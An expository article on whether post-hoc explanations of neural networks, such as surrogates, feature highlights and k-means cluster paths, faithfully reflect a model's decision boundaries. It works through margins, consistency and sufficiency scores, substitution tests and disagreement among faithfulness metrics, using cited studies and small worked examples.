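# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations: how simplified accounts of a model's internals can misstate its decision boundaries

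## Post-hoc explanations, internal representations and decision boundaries

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's behaviour that leaves the model unchanged. Researchers usually want one for a neural network, which turns an input such as a photograph into a prediction through thousands or billions of arithmetic steps, too many for a person to follow. They have built tools that summarise these steps as, for example, a list of influential words or a few groups of similar images. The summary leaves things out, and whether the omissions matter depends on how the network separates one class of input from another.

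### One image through a small network

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small one to tell cats from dogs. Its inputs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so the network receives only 3,072 numbers per image.

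The first three stages are convolutional. Each one slides a 3×3 window over the picture, computes weighted sums of the values inside it, and replaces negative results with zero. The second and third stages also shrink the picture by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 block. Three fully connected layers follow. They discard the grid, and each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before.

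| Stage | Output | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 32×32 pixels, 3 colours | 3,072 |
| Convolution 1 | 32×32 positions, 4 values each | 4,096 |
| Convolution 2 | 16×16 positions, 8 values each | 2,048 |
| Convolution 3 | 8×8 positions, 16 values each | 1,024 |
| Fully connected 1 | a plain list | 32 |
| Fully connected 2 | a plain list | 16 |
| Fully connected 3 | one score for cat, one for dog | 2 |

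The network predicts the class with the higher score. If an image scores 2.1 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the network predicts "cat".

The list of numbers that a layer outputs for a given image is the image's *representation* at that layer, also called its activation. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, point out that one can split a network at any hidden layer into a part that extracts features and a part that uses them to classify the input. Splitting the cat-and-dog network just before its last layer gives a representation of 16 numbers, written *h* from here on. Each image is a point in a 16-dimensional space, and the last layer is a very simple classifier that only determines which side of a boundary the point lies on.

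Accuracy is a poor guide to what the 16 numbers encode. Kroeger and Bindschaedler pasted a small coloured square onto 90% of their training images, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network got 96.5% of test images right when the squares followed the same rule, but only 54%, close to chance, when the researchers randomised the colours. It had learned to sort squares by colour and almost nothing about animals. Nobody could have detected this from the first accuracy figure alone, and catching such problems is a major reason people want explanations.

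### The decision boundary and the margin

The *decision boundary* is the set of points at which the model's predicted class changes. With two classes, it lies where the two scores tie. With more than two, Jiang and colleagues define a separate boundary for each pair of classes *i* and *j*, namely the points where the two scores are equal. (A tie between two classes that are both losing to a third makes no difference to the prediction, so only ties for first place count in practice.)

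At the last layer of the cat-and-dog network the boundary has an exact and rather simple form. Each score is a weighted sum of the 16 numbers plus a constant:

- cat score = w_cat·h + b_cat
- dog score = w_dog·h + b_dog

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Subtracting the second line from the first gives w·h + b, where *w* is the difference between the two sets of weights and *b* is the difference between the two constants. The decision is cat if this value is positive and dog if it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where w·h + b = 0, which would be a straight line if *h* had two entries and a plane if it had three. In 16 dimensions it is the equivalent flat surface, called a hyperplane. A layer that classifies a representation using one weighted sum per class is a *linear readout*.

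The *margin* is the distance from a representation to the decision boundary. For a linear readout,

margin = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of *w*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula follows in two steps. The shortest route from *h* to a flat surface runs at right angles to it, which here means along the direction of *w*. Moving a distance *t* in that direction changes w·h + b by t‖w‖, so bringing it to zero takes a move of exactly |w·h + b| / ‖w‖. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, give the same closed form for linear classifiers. Their general definition covers curved boundaries too: the margin is the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. It follows that no change smaller than the margin can flip it, whatever the direction.

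For example, suppose *h* has only two entries, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ‖w‖ = 5.

| Image | h | w·h + b | Prediction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 20 | cat | 4 |
| B | (1, 0.75) | 1 | cat | 0.2 |
| C | (1, 0.25) | −1 | dog | 0.2 |

A and B are about 3.8 apart and get the same prediction, while B and C are only 0.5 apart and get different ones. The distance between two representations is therefore a weak guide to whether they get the same prediction, which depends on whether the decision boundary separates them.

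There is no such simple formula for earlier layers. The boundary bends when it is drawn in the space of the pixels or of any early layer, because every later layer that sets negative values to zero adds folds to it. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes these boundaries as non-convex and typically high-dimensional, which is why researchers consider exact margins intractable. Jiang and colleagues approximate the margin by dividing the gap between two class scores by the length of the difference between the scores' gradients (a gradient records how fast a score changes as the representation moves in each direction). This in effect treats the boundary as flat near the point. At the last layer of the cat-and-dog network, the gradient difference is just *w*, so the approximation is exact and matches the formula above, apart from a sign that shows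 which side of the boundary the point is on.

A margin also says little about whether a point is "close" to the boundary unless it is measured relative to the spread of the representations. Jiang and colleagues note that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant does not change how a network of this type classifies any input. But this rescaling does change the distances. For example, doubling every entry of *h* while halving *w* leaves w·h + b unchanged and doubles the margin. They therefore divide each margin by a measure of how spread out the representations at that layer are.

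Guo and Zhang warn that a network's layers distort distances, so training it to have wide margins in its representations does not necessarily widen them in the input space. An image can be far from the boundary when represented as 16 numbers and still be a few faint pixel changes away from another class.

That second situation seems to be common. *Adversarial examples* are inputs altered very slightly to flip the prediction. Guo and Zhang show a photograph that a standard image classifier labels "purse" after a perturbation so faint that they amplified it tenfold for the illustration. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) infers from such examples that natural images lie near the decision boundary with high probability. The same networks tolerate random noise fairly well, so the boundary must be close in certain directions and much further away in most others.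 This evidence concerns distances between images, so whether representations at a late layer also lie near the boundary would have to be measured for each network.

### Readable models and explained ones

One response to these problems is to use models that don't need explaining. A model is readable by design, or "interpretable", if its form is simple enough for a person to see how it reaches its predictions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a class. A person can understand a small tree as a whole. If a tree is large but not too deep, they can still check a single prediction by reading the questions along one path. Neither is possible with the cat-and-dog network, because the layer sizes above give it roughly 35,000 adjustable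 numbers, which is tiny for a neural network but far too many for a person to read.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people choose opaque models far too readily. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that the US justice system uses in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict rearrest equally well. More generally, she argues that simple and complex models tend to perform about the same when the data consist of meaningful, structured features and are properly prepared.

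Her argument is strongest for tables of that sort. She grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, though she maintains that designers can make vision models more readable in some ways without losing accuracy. But many people who need an explanation did not choose the model. An auditor who receives a finished network can only explain it after the fact or leave it unexplained. For similar reasons, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* for methods that work on any model, since many of the best classifiers of their day were not readable and a general method would also cover future ones.

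Post-hoc methods differ in how much of the model they cover. A *local* explanation accounts for one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can weigh that list against what she knows when deciding whether to act on the prediction. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour across all its inputs, which is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to install the model. A good local explanation is not enough for that decision, because a feature that matters for one patient may hardly matter for the rest.

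Methods also differ in the access they need. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, separates model-agnostic methods, which apply to any model, from model-specific ones, such as those that analyse the features a neural network has learned. A method that works on representations needs access to the network's internals.

### Surrogates and k-means

Two simplifying devices are common in this field. The first is the *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to the original model's predictions instead of to the true answers. A surrogate may imitate the original everywhere or, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' method LIME, only near one input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the original model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum to those predictions, with the closest copies counting most. Geometrically, this approximates a short stretch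 of a curved boundary with a straight line.

The second device is *k-means*, an algorithm that sorts points into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Some explanation methods run it on a layer's representations and describe each image by the group it falls into.

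K-means uses only the distances between representations, not *w*, *b* or the class scores. With two centres and the three invented images above, it puts A in one group and B and C in the other, although the model classifies B as a cat and C as a dog. Surrogates do use the model's predictions, but a linear surrogate can't match a bent boundary everywhere.

The harm from simplifying an explanation depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reflects how the model actually reaches its predictions. Kroeger and Bindschaedler, whose own method uses k-means, caution that grouping discards distance information and can mislead users about a model's decision boundaries. A person who reads such an explanation usually has no other view of the model to check it against, so they may not notice if they are wrong about where its prediction changes.

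## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on natural language processing (NLP), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing. They distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often confused with it.

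Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its output will sound human, but nothing in its training ties that output to what the classifier computed. They think this combination may be the worst case. A judge who reads a convincing but false account of a reoffending score will believe it and act on it.

Researchers can't measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because the raters don't know how the model works. If they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that compare explanations with the correct answers, because an explanation should account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

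Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations with highlighted words more and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

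### Matching the outputs and matching the process

The easiest way to check an explanation against the model is to compare their predictions. If the explanation can classify inputs on its own, as a surrogate decision tree can, researchers run it and the model on the same inputs. The share of inputs on which they agree is the explanation's *fidelity*. Other explanations, such as a list of words, make no predictions. For these, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a workaround called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and guess what the model predicted.

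A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be completely wrong about how a model decides. Suppose the cat-and-dog network, which learned to sort images by their coloured squares, is explained with a surrogate that recognises animals perfectly. The surrogate agrees with the network exactly when the network is right. Its fidelity is therefore 96.5% on test images where the squares follow the training rule, even though the network relies on the squares rather than the animals. When the colours are random, fidelity drops to 54%.

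Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But two models could agree on every possible input and still reason differently. Repeated addition and long multiplication, for example, always give the same product by different steps.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain networks through their internal computations, want an explanation to do more than match a network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require an explanation to refer to real entities inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make falsifiable predictions. This standard is hard to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two studies of the same algorithmic task that gave apparently valid explanations of the same model but described contradictory mechanisms.

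Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They ask instead for a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two such measures. A model *f* gives each input *x* a prediction f(x), and an explainer *e* gives it an explanation e(x), such as a rule, a set of words or a similar image. The measures also depend on a distribution μ, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in practice.

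Their running example is a model that labels landscape photographs by biome. For one photograph it predicts "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". This suggests two checks:

- *Consistency*: all photographs that receive the explanation "contains a zebra" should get the same prediction.
- *Sufficiency*: all photographs that do contain a zebra should be labelled savannah, even those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

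Both become probabilities. Write π for the explanation e(x). Let C_π be the set of inputs that receive π, and C_x the set of inputs to which π applies, whether or not they receive it. Then

- consistency at x = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)], with x′ drawn from C_π
- sufficiency at x = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)], with x′ drawn from C_x

In both cases x′ follows μ restricted to the set. The global scores are the averages over all inputs x, again weighted by μ.

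The two scores can differ for the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a model to predict from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000, and explained its predictions with Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules. For a 38-year-old who works in farming or fishing, they compared a loose rule with one that adds conditions.

| | Loose rule | Tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
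| Records that received the rule | 2,364 | 53 |
| ...of which the model predicted low earnings | 2,364 | 53 |
| Records that the rule fits | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| ...of which the model predicted low earnings | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Estimated consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Estimated sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Both rules are perfectly consistent, but someone who applied the loose rule to everyone it fits would misjudge the model's prediction about 5% of the time.

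Consistency can also be interpreted as a guessing game. A player sees only the explanation and guesses the model's prediction, choosing each class with probability equal to its frequency among the inputs with that explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues call this player the Gibbs decoder and show that its accuracy equals the global consistency.

Suppose ten images share an explanation and the model classifies eight as cats and two as dogs. The Gibbs decoder guesses "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, so its chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Always guessing "cat" would be right 80% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the Gibbs decoder's error is at least as large as the error from always guessing the most common class, and at most twice as large. Here the errors are 0.32 and 0.20.

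The 0.32 is also the group's *Gini index*, a standard measure of how mixed a group is: the probability that two random draws from it belong to different classes. Averaging over all groups gives

global consistency = 1 − Σ μ(C_π) × (Gini index of the predictions in C_π)

where the sum runs over all explanations π. Dasgupta and colleagues state this for decision trees, where each leaf corresponds to one explanation. The same algebra holds whenever every input receives exactly one explanation. If, in addition, each explanation applies only to the inputs that receive it, as with tree leaves or k-means groups, sufficiency equals consistency. The faithfulness of a clustering, in this sense, is a matter of how mixed the model's predictions are inside each cluster.

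By this formula, consistency can't fall below 0.5 when there are two classes. An explainer that gives every input the same explanation scores 0.82 if the model predicts one class 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A consistency of 0.85 would therefore be impressive for a model that predicts both classes equally often, but nearly meaningless for this one.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

Nobody can check every possible input, so Dasgupta and colleagues estimate the scores from a sample of *n* inputs. For each input, they take the other sampled inputs with the same explanation and compute the share that also have the same prediction. They then average these shares:

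estimate = (1/n) Σ (M − 1) / (N − 1)

For each input in the sum, N is the number of sampled inputs with its explanation, and M is the number of those that also have its prediction. Subtracting 1 leaves out the input itself. If no other input shares the explanation, N − 1 is zero and the estimator counts that term as 0. (For sufficiency, N counts the inputs to which the explanation applies.)

The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

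4/n + (Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)))²

where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive the explanation π and q(π) is the share to which it applies. The term 4/n shrinks as the sample grows, whatever the explanations look like. The other term becomes small only when the sample is large enough for most explanations to come up more than once, so an explainer with many distinct explanations needs a large sample.

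Dasgupta and colleagues checked this with decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the true score was 1. For a tree with 64 leaves, a very small number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples.

A larger sample doesn't help estimate consistency if no explanation in it repeats. The proof uses an infinite set of inputs and a model that predicts each of two classes half the time. One explainer gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. Another pairs each input with one from the opposite class and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample almost surely won't contain both members of any pair, so every explanation in it will appear exactly once under either explainer, and no estimator can distinguish the two.

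This problem shows up in their experiment on text. They trained a linear model on 80% of a set of 10,433 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative, and tested four ways of highlighting words. The scores are averages over five samples of 1,000 examples.

| Explainer | What it highlights | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | the word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
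| Anchors | words chosen by testing the model from outside | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First Word | the first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All Words | the entire text | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 0.0 for All Words is an artefact. No two reviews had the same text, so every term in the estimate was zero. The true score is 1.0 by definition, since identical inputs always get the same prediction.

The same artefact must have lowered the other scores. A true consistency of 0.37 is impossible with two classes, so part of First Word's low score comes from words that opened only one review in the sample. The ranking of the first three explainers is more trustworthy than their exact scores. Top Coefficient's explanations repeated less often than those of Anchors or First Word, which should have lowered its score, but it still came first.

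One remedy is to treat similar explanations as identical. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into numerical contributions from each feature. SHAP's true consistency is 1, but on the earnings data the estimate was 0.02, because exact contributions almost never repeat. Reducing them to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95, while keeping only their signs gave 0.68. On a chess dataset, the estimate stayed at 0.0 with one decimal place and was 0.33 with signs only. The score therefore depends heavily on how the researcher chooses to group the explanations after producing them.

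An explainer's score also depends on the population it is used on. Dasgupta and colleagues split the earnings data into two populations with different proportions of high and low earners and compared four explainers. Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). Some of this difference may reflect the class proportions, which strongly affect the floor. Either way, a score measured on one population may not hold for another, and they advise checking an explainer on the people or cases it will serve before deploying it.

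### Explanations that repeat the label

An explainer can have perfect global consistency without giving any reason for the model's predictions. It could simply restate each prediction, as in "the model predicts cat because it classifies this image as a cat". By construction, the model classifies every input that receives this explanation as a cat. Every group of inputs with the same explanation therefore has a Gini index of zero, and the global consistency is 1.

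Consistency is still necessary, because if two inputs get the same explanation but different predictions, the explanation must have left out whatever made the difference. But a high consistency score can't show that the explanation contains a reason for the prediction.

Sufficiency gives some protection against explanations that restate the prediction, because Dasgupta and colleagues require that whether an explanation applies to an input depends only on the input, not on its predicted label. "Is classified as a cat" fails that requirement. An explainer can still encode the label, for example by highlighting the top left corner of every image classified as a cat and the top right corner of every image classified as a dog. Anyone who notices the pattern can guess every prediction, though neither corner influenced the model.

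*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines *label leakage* for methods that select some features of an input. A method leaks if knowing which features it selected changes the probability of a label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that methods which start from the predicted class can leak it. Such a method can make the predicted class look more likely than it is and omit features that point to another class.

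There is a similar reason to be cautious about SHAP's perfect consistency. Its contributions always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so adding them to that constant recovers the prediction even if SHAP assigns them to the wrong features.

A faithful explanation can also get a perfect score. Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024), in *DISCRET*, use consistency as their main measure of faithfulness for a system that estimates how much a treatment would help a particular person. The system writes a rule that describes the person, retrieves past cases that fit the rule, and calculates its estimate from those cases. The same rule always retrieves the same cases, so consistency is close to 100%. Most of the post-hoc explainers they applied to a conventional network scored extremely low. DISCRET's rules do produce its predictions, but a label-repeating explainer would get the same score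 without explaining anything, so telling the two apart requires knowing how each explanation was produced.

### Putting the simplified representation back

A more direct way to test an account of the network's internals is to intervene in them. If an explanation replaces a representation with something simpler, researchers can put the simpler version back into the network and see whether the output changes. This *substitution test* has three steps:

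1. Run an input through the network up to the chosen layer and record its representation *h*.
2. Replace *h* with the simplified vector, for example the centre of its k-means group.
3. Run the remaining layers on the replacement and compare the output with the original one.

Repeating this for many inputs gives the share of predictions that stay the same. It also gives the average change in the scores, which is worth reporting separately.

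The small linear readout from the previous section, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, shows why. It predicted "cat" when w·h + b was positive. If images B at (1, 0.75) and C at (1, 0.25) fall into one group with a new image D at (1, 1), the group's mean is (1, 0.67), which gives w·h + b ≈ 0.67.

| Image | w·h + b before | w·h + b after | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.67 | cat | cat |
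| C | −1 | 0.67 | dog | cat |
| D | 2 | 0.67 | cat | cat |

The substitution leaves two of the three predicted labels unchanged. C's label changes because the network relied on information that the substitution removed. D keeps its label, but its score falls by two-thirds, which a count of unchanged labels would not show.

This test uses the network's own later layers, unlike a comparison with a surrogate. But the replacement, an average of several representations, may be unlike anything a real input produces, and the later layers may respond to it in ways they never do in normal use. The output could then change because the replacement is unusual, not because information is missing.

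Label leakage is possible here too. If someone replaced the representation of every predicted cat with one vector far on the cat side of the boundary, and did the same for dogs, every prediction would stay the same, but nobody would have learned anything. K-means avoids this problem because it never uses the predictions. Researchers have applied the test to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, as well as to small classifiers.

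### Whether faithfulness metrics agree

Many post-hoc explanations score or select features of the input, and researchers have devised dozens of metrics for these. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders:

- *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the model's score for its prediction falls when one deletes the selected words. A larger fall is better.
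- *Sufficiency*, in a different sense from that of Dasgupta and colleagues, measures how far the score falls when one keeps only the selected words. A smaller fall is better.
- *Infidelity* applies to numerical importance scores. It is the average squared gap between the change in the model's score that the numbers predict and the change that actually occurs when one alters the input. A smaller gap is better.

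The first two can conflict. Suppose a model gives the review "superb, never dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and one explanation selects "superb" while another selects "never".

| Selected word | Score with only that word | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| never | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

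In the phrase "superb, never dull", the word "superb" is enough for a positive prediction, but the model can do without it because "never dull" is also praise. "Never" means little alone, but removing it leaves "superb, dull". A metric that keeps only the top-ranked word therefore favors "superb", while one that removes that word favors "never", and neither result is wrong. Infidelity also depends on the size of the importance scores. Doubling every score leaves the top-ranked words the same, so the other two metrics don't change, but infidelity generally does.

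Two papers that report "sufficiency" may have measured different things because terminology varies. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it as the extent to which two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, which Dasgupta and colleagues call consistency.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) compared 13 explanation methods across eight datasets, using models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Several faithfulness metrics, including a version of sufficiency and others based on removing features, ranked the methods in much the same order. Infidelity and a metric called monotonicity showed no correlation with the rest, and Saifullah and colleagues judge both unreliable.

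Infidelity does sometimes correlate with other metrics, though. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that builds a predictor from an explanation and tests how well that predictor reproduces the model's output on new data. When the comparison stayed within one dataset, model and data split, this metric had a rank correlation of 0.433 with infidelity and 0.452 with a metric based on removing features. How much metrics agree seems to depend on the models, the data and the version of each metric.

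Faithfulness metrics seem to agree less on explanations written in ordinary language. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two yes-or-no metrics on language models' explanations of their answers. On ECQA, a set of question-answering problems, the metrics disagreed in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across four models.

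Disagreement between metrics doesn't show which one is wrong, and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that there is no ground truth to check them against. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes judging a metric by its *diagnosticity*, the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. Each pair it tested consisted of a real explanation and a random one, which are easy to tell apart. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in the word-deleting sense, did best on this test.

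Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test faithfulness metrics by editing what language models "know". For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and a good metric should detect this.

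One study tested seven faithfulness metrics on four tasks with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. No metric beat the 50% expected from guessing on every task with both models. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, did significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model. Four of the metrics were also tested on models of up to 72 billion parameters and did not clearly improve with model size.

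Two details weaken this result. Some metrics return only yes or no, so they often give both explanations the same score, and Zaman and Srivastava count ties as failures, which probably explains most of the diagnosticity scores near zero. The edits also seem to have failed in the analogies task, where the models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one in more than half of the pairs. But no metric significantly beat chance on the multi-step reasoning task either, where the edits appeared to work better.

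Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity about what an explanation claims, rather than from measurement error. A highlighted word can mean "the prediction depends on this" or "this is enough for the prediction", and nobody can check whether the explanation is accurate before settling which it means. They recommend choosing a metric according to what the explanation is for. Their case study is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to state the principal reasons for the decision and describe factors the lender actually considered.

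That analysis covers only explanations that score or select features, but the principle extends to groups of images. Giving one explanation to a cluster of images implies, at a minimum, that the model classifies them alike, and consistency tests whether it does.

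## How clustering turns internal activations into an explanation

In October 2025, Kroeger and Bindschaedler proposed *cluster paths*, which apply k-means at several layers of a network and describe each input by the group it falls into at each one. A group's *centroid* is its mean, and its *cell* is the region of representation space closer to that centroid than to any other. The explanation is a short list of cells, so inputs in the same cells get the same explanation.

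### Building and reading a path

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run training images through the finished network and record each one's representation at a few chosen layers.
2. Run k-means separately at each of these layers, number the clusters and store their centroids.
3. Run a new image through the network, find the nearest centroid at each chosen layer and write down its number.
4. Read the numbers in order. An image nearest to centroid 2, then 5, then 1 has the path 2→5→1.
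5. Collect other images with the same path and look for what they have in common.

Someone has to choose the layers and the number of clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler skip the earliest layers, which mostly pick up basic visual features. At each remaining layer, they use the smallest number of clusters beyond which adding more barely improves how well the path predicts the network's output.

The last step depends on a person's judgement. One of Kroeger and Bindschaedler's networks classifies hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Two of its "blond" paths, 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2, differ only at the first chosen layer. The images on 4→0→0→2 mostly show women with dirty-blond hair against warm, earthy backgrounds, while those on 3→0→0→2 show platinum-blond hair against black or white. Path 4→0→0→2 also contains several brown-haired people whom the network misclassified as blond.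 Kroeger and Bindschaedler think the background colour and the person's gender most likely outweighed the hair colour. Their explanation is plausible, but the images have many things in common, and the procedure doesn't test which of them the network used. They describe their paths as statistical correlations, not causal findings.

They hypothesize that if two inputs follow the same path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts and will treat them similarly. The claim about similar treatment is easy to test because it is a form of consistency, with the path as the explanation. It is harder to test whether the inputs share concepts, because two images share a cluster whenever they have the same nearest centroid, however far away it is. If a layer has only two clusters, every image has to go into one of them, including images that resemble neither group.

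### Complexity and the random forest

Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure the complexity of an explanation by the number of possible paths, which is the product of the cluster counts:

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

where K₁ is the number of clusters at the first chosen layer and L is the number of chosen layers. Five clusters at each of four layers give 625 possible paths, and doubling the clusters at one layer doubles the total. Far fewer occur in practice. The hair-colour images followed 131 different paths, and the 40 most common covered about 93% of the images.

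To measure how much a path reveals about the prediction, they encode the path as a string of zeros and ones. With three clusters per layer, the path 0→2→1 becomes 100 001 010, where the position of each 1 marks the cluster. They then train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the network's output from these strings. On the hair-colour task, the forest's fidelity on held-out images ranged from 71% to about 90%, depending on the layers and the number of clusters.

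This score probably overstates what a user learns. The forest was trained on thousands of paths paired with the network's predictions, while a user sees a few dozen images. The last chosen layer also consists of the class scores, so the path includes a coarse copy of the answer that the forest must predict. This is a mild form of label leakage, though it can't explain the whole result, because the earlier layers alone gave 78%.

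### The red and blue squares

The main test of whether paths reveal what a network has learned used the cat-and-dog network, which sorts images by the colour of a pasted square. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered 10,000 training images at the last convolutional stage and the three fully connected layers, using 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters respectively. That allows 24 paths, but three of them contain 9,997 of the images.

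| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed, about 80–90 of each colour |

The paths in this table follow the colour of the square even when it conflicts with the animal. Only two images on the blue path had a square of another colour, so at least 50 of its 52 cats had blue squares and were grouped with the dogs. By the same reasoning, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the red path had red squares.

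The researchers found the same shortcut with other methods. They looked up the 75 training images with the most similar representations to each image, and more than 90% of the neighbours of red-square images also had red squares. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted almost only the square. This is good evidence that the network relies on colour, but weaker evidence that cluster paths would expose a shortcut nobody suspected, because Kroeger and Bindschaedler had planted this one and knew to count the colours.

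The path with 416 cats and 431 dogs exists because the last layer was given a third cluster, after trials with different cluster counts kept revealing a region that fitted neither colour rule. With only two clusters at that layer, some of these images would probably have joined the red path, and a user would have concluded that the network detected a red square where there was none. Even with the extra cluster, the 847 images share their first three steps with the red path. Either the network processes a green square much like a red one until the last layer, or two clusters per layer are too few to show the difference.

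### Purity counts the wrong labels

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report each path's *purity*, the share of its images that belong to its most common class. Average purity, weighted by path size, was 0.96 on test images whose squares followed the training rule and 0.54 when the colours were random.

The "class" in purity appears to mean an image's true label rather than the class the network predicted, so purity probably doesn't bear on faithfulness. The paper describes the metric as measuring how uniform the class labels are, and its two values closely track the network's accuracy on the same images (96.5% and 54%).

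The 847 images with mixed squares have a purity of 431/847, or 0.51, whatever the network calls them. If it called all of them dogs, the path would be perfectly consistent, and the network would be wrong about the cats. If it called half of them dogs and half cats, consistency would be about 0.5, because the path would group images that the network separates. Purity can also be high when consistency is low. A path that contains only cats has a purity of 1 even if the network mistakes half of them for dogs.

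The drop from 0.96 to 0.54 therefore comes mainly from the test images, whose squares no longer matched the animals. Kroeger and Bindschaedler note that the network kept predicting by colour, so purity based on its predictions should have stayed high on the red and blue paths. Recalculating purity from predictions instead of labels would be easy, but they give fidelity scores only for the hair-colour network. The experiment shows that the paths track the squares, but it doesn't measure how well they track the network's decisions.

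### Paths through an ImageNet transformer

Kroeger and Bindschaedler ran their largest test on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them through a series of blocks. This one has 12 blocks and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million images. The test used 20 clusters at each of three blocks and 100 for the final class scores, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 possible paths.

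A sample of 150,000 images followed 28,712 of the roughly 800,000 possible paths, or 3.6%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the network's representations concentrate on a small fraction of the paths. But 150,000 images can follow at most 150,000 paths, so the figure could not have exceeded 19%. The average of about five images per path is a more useful measure.

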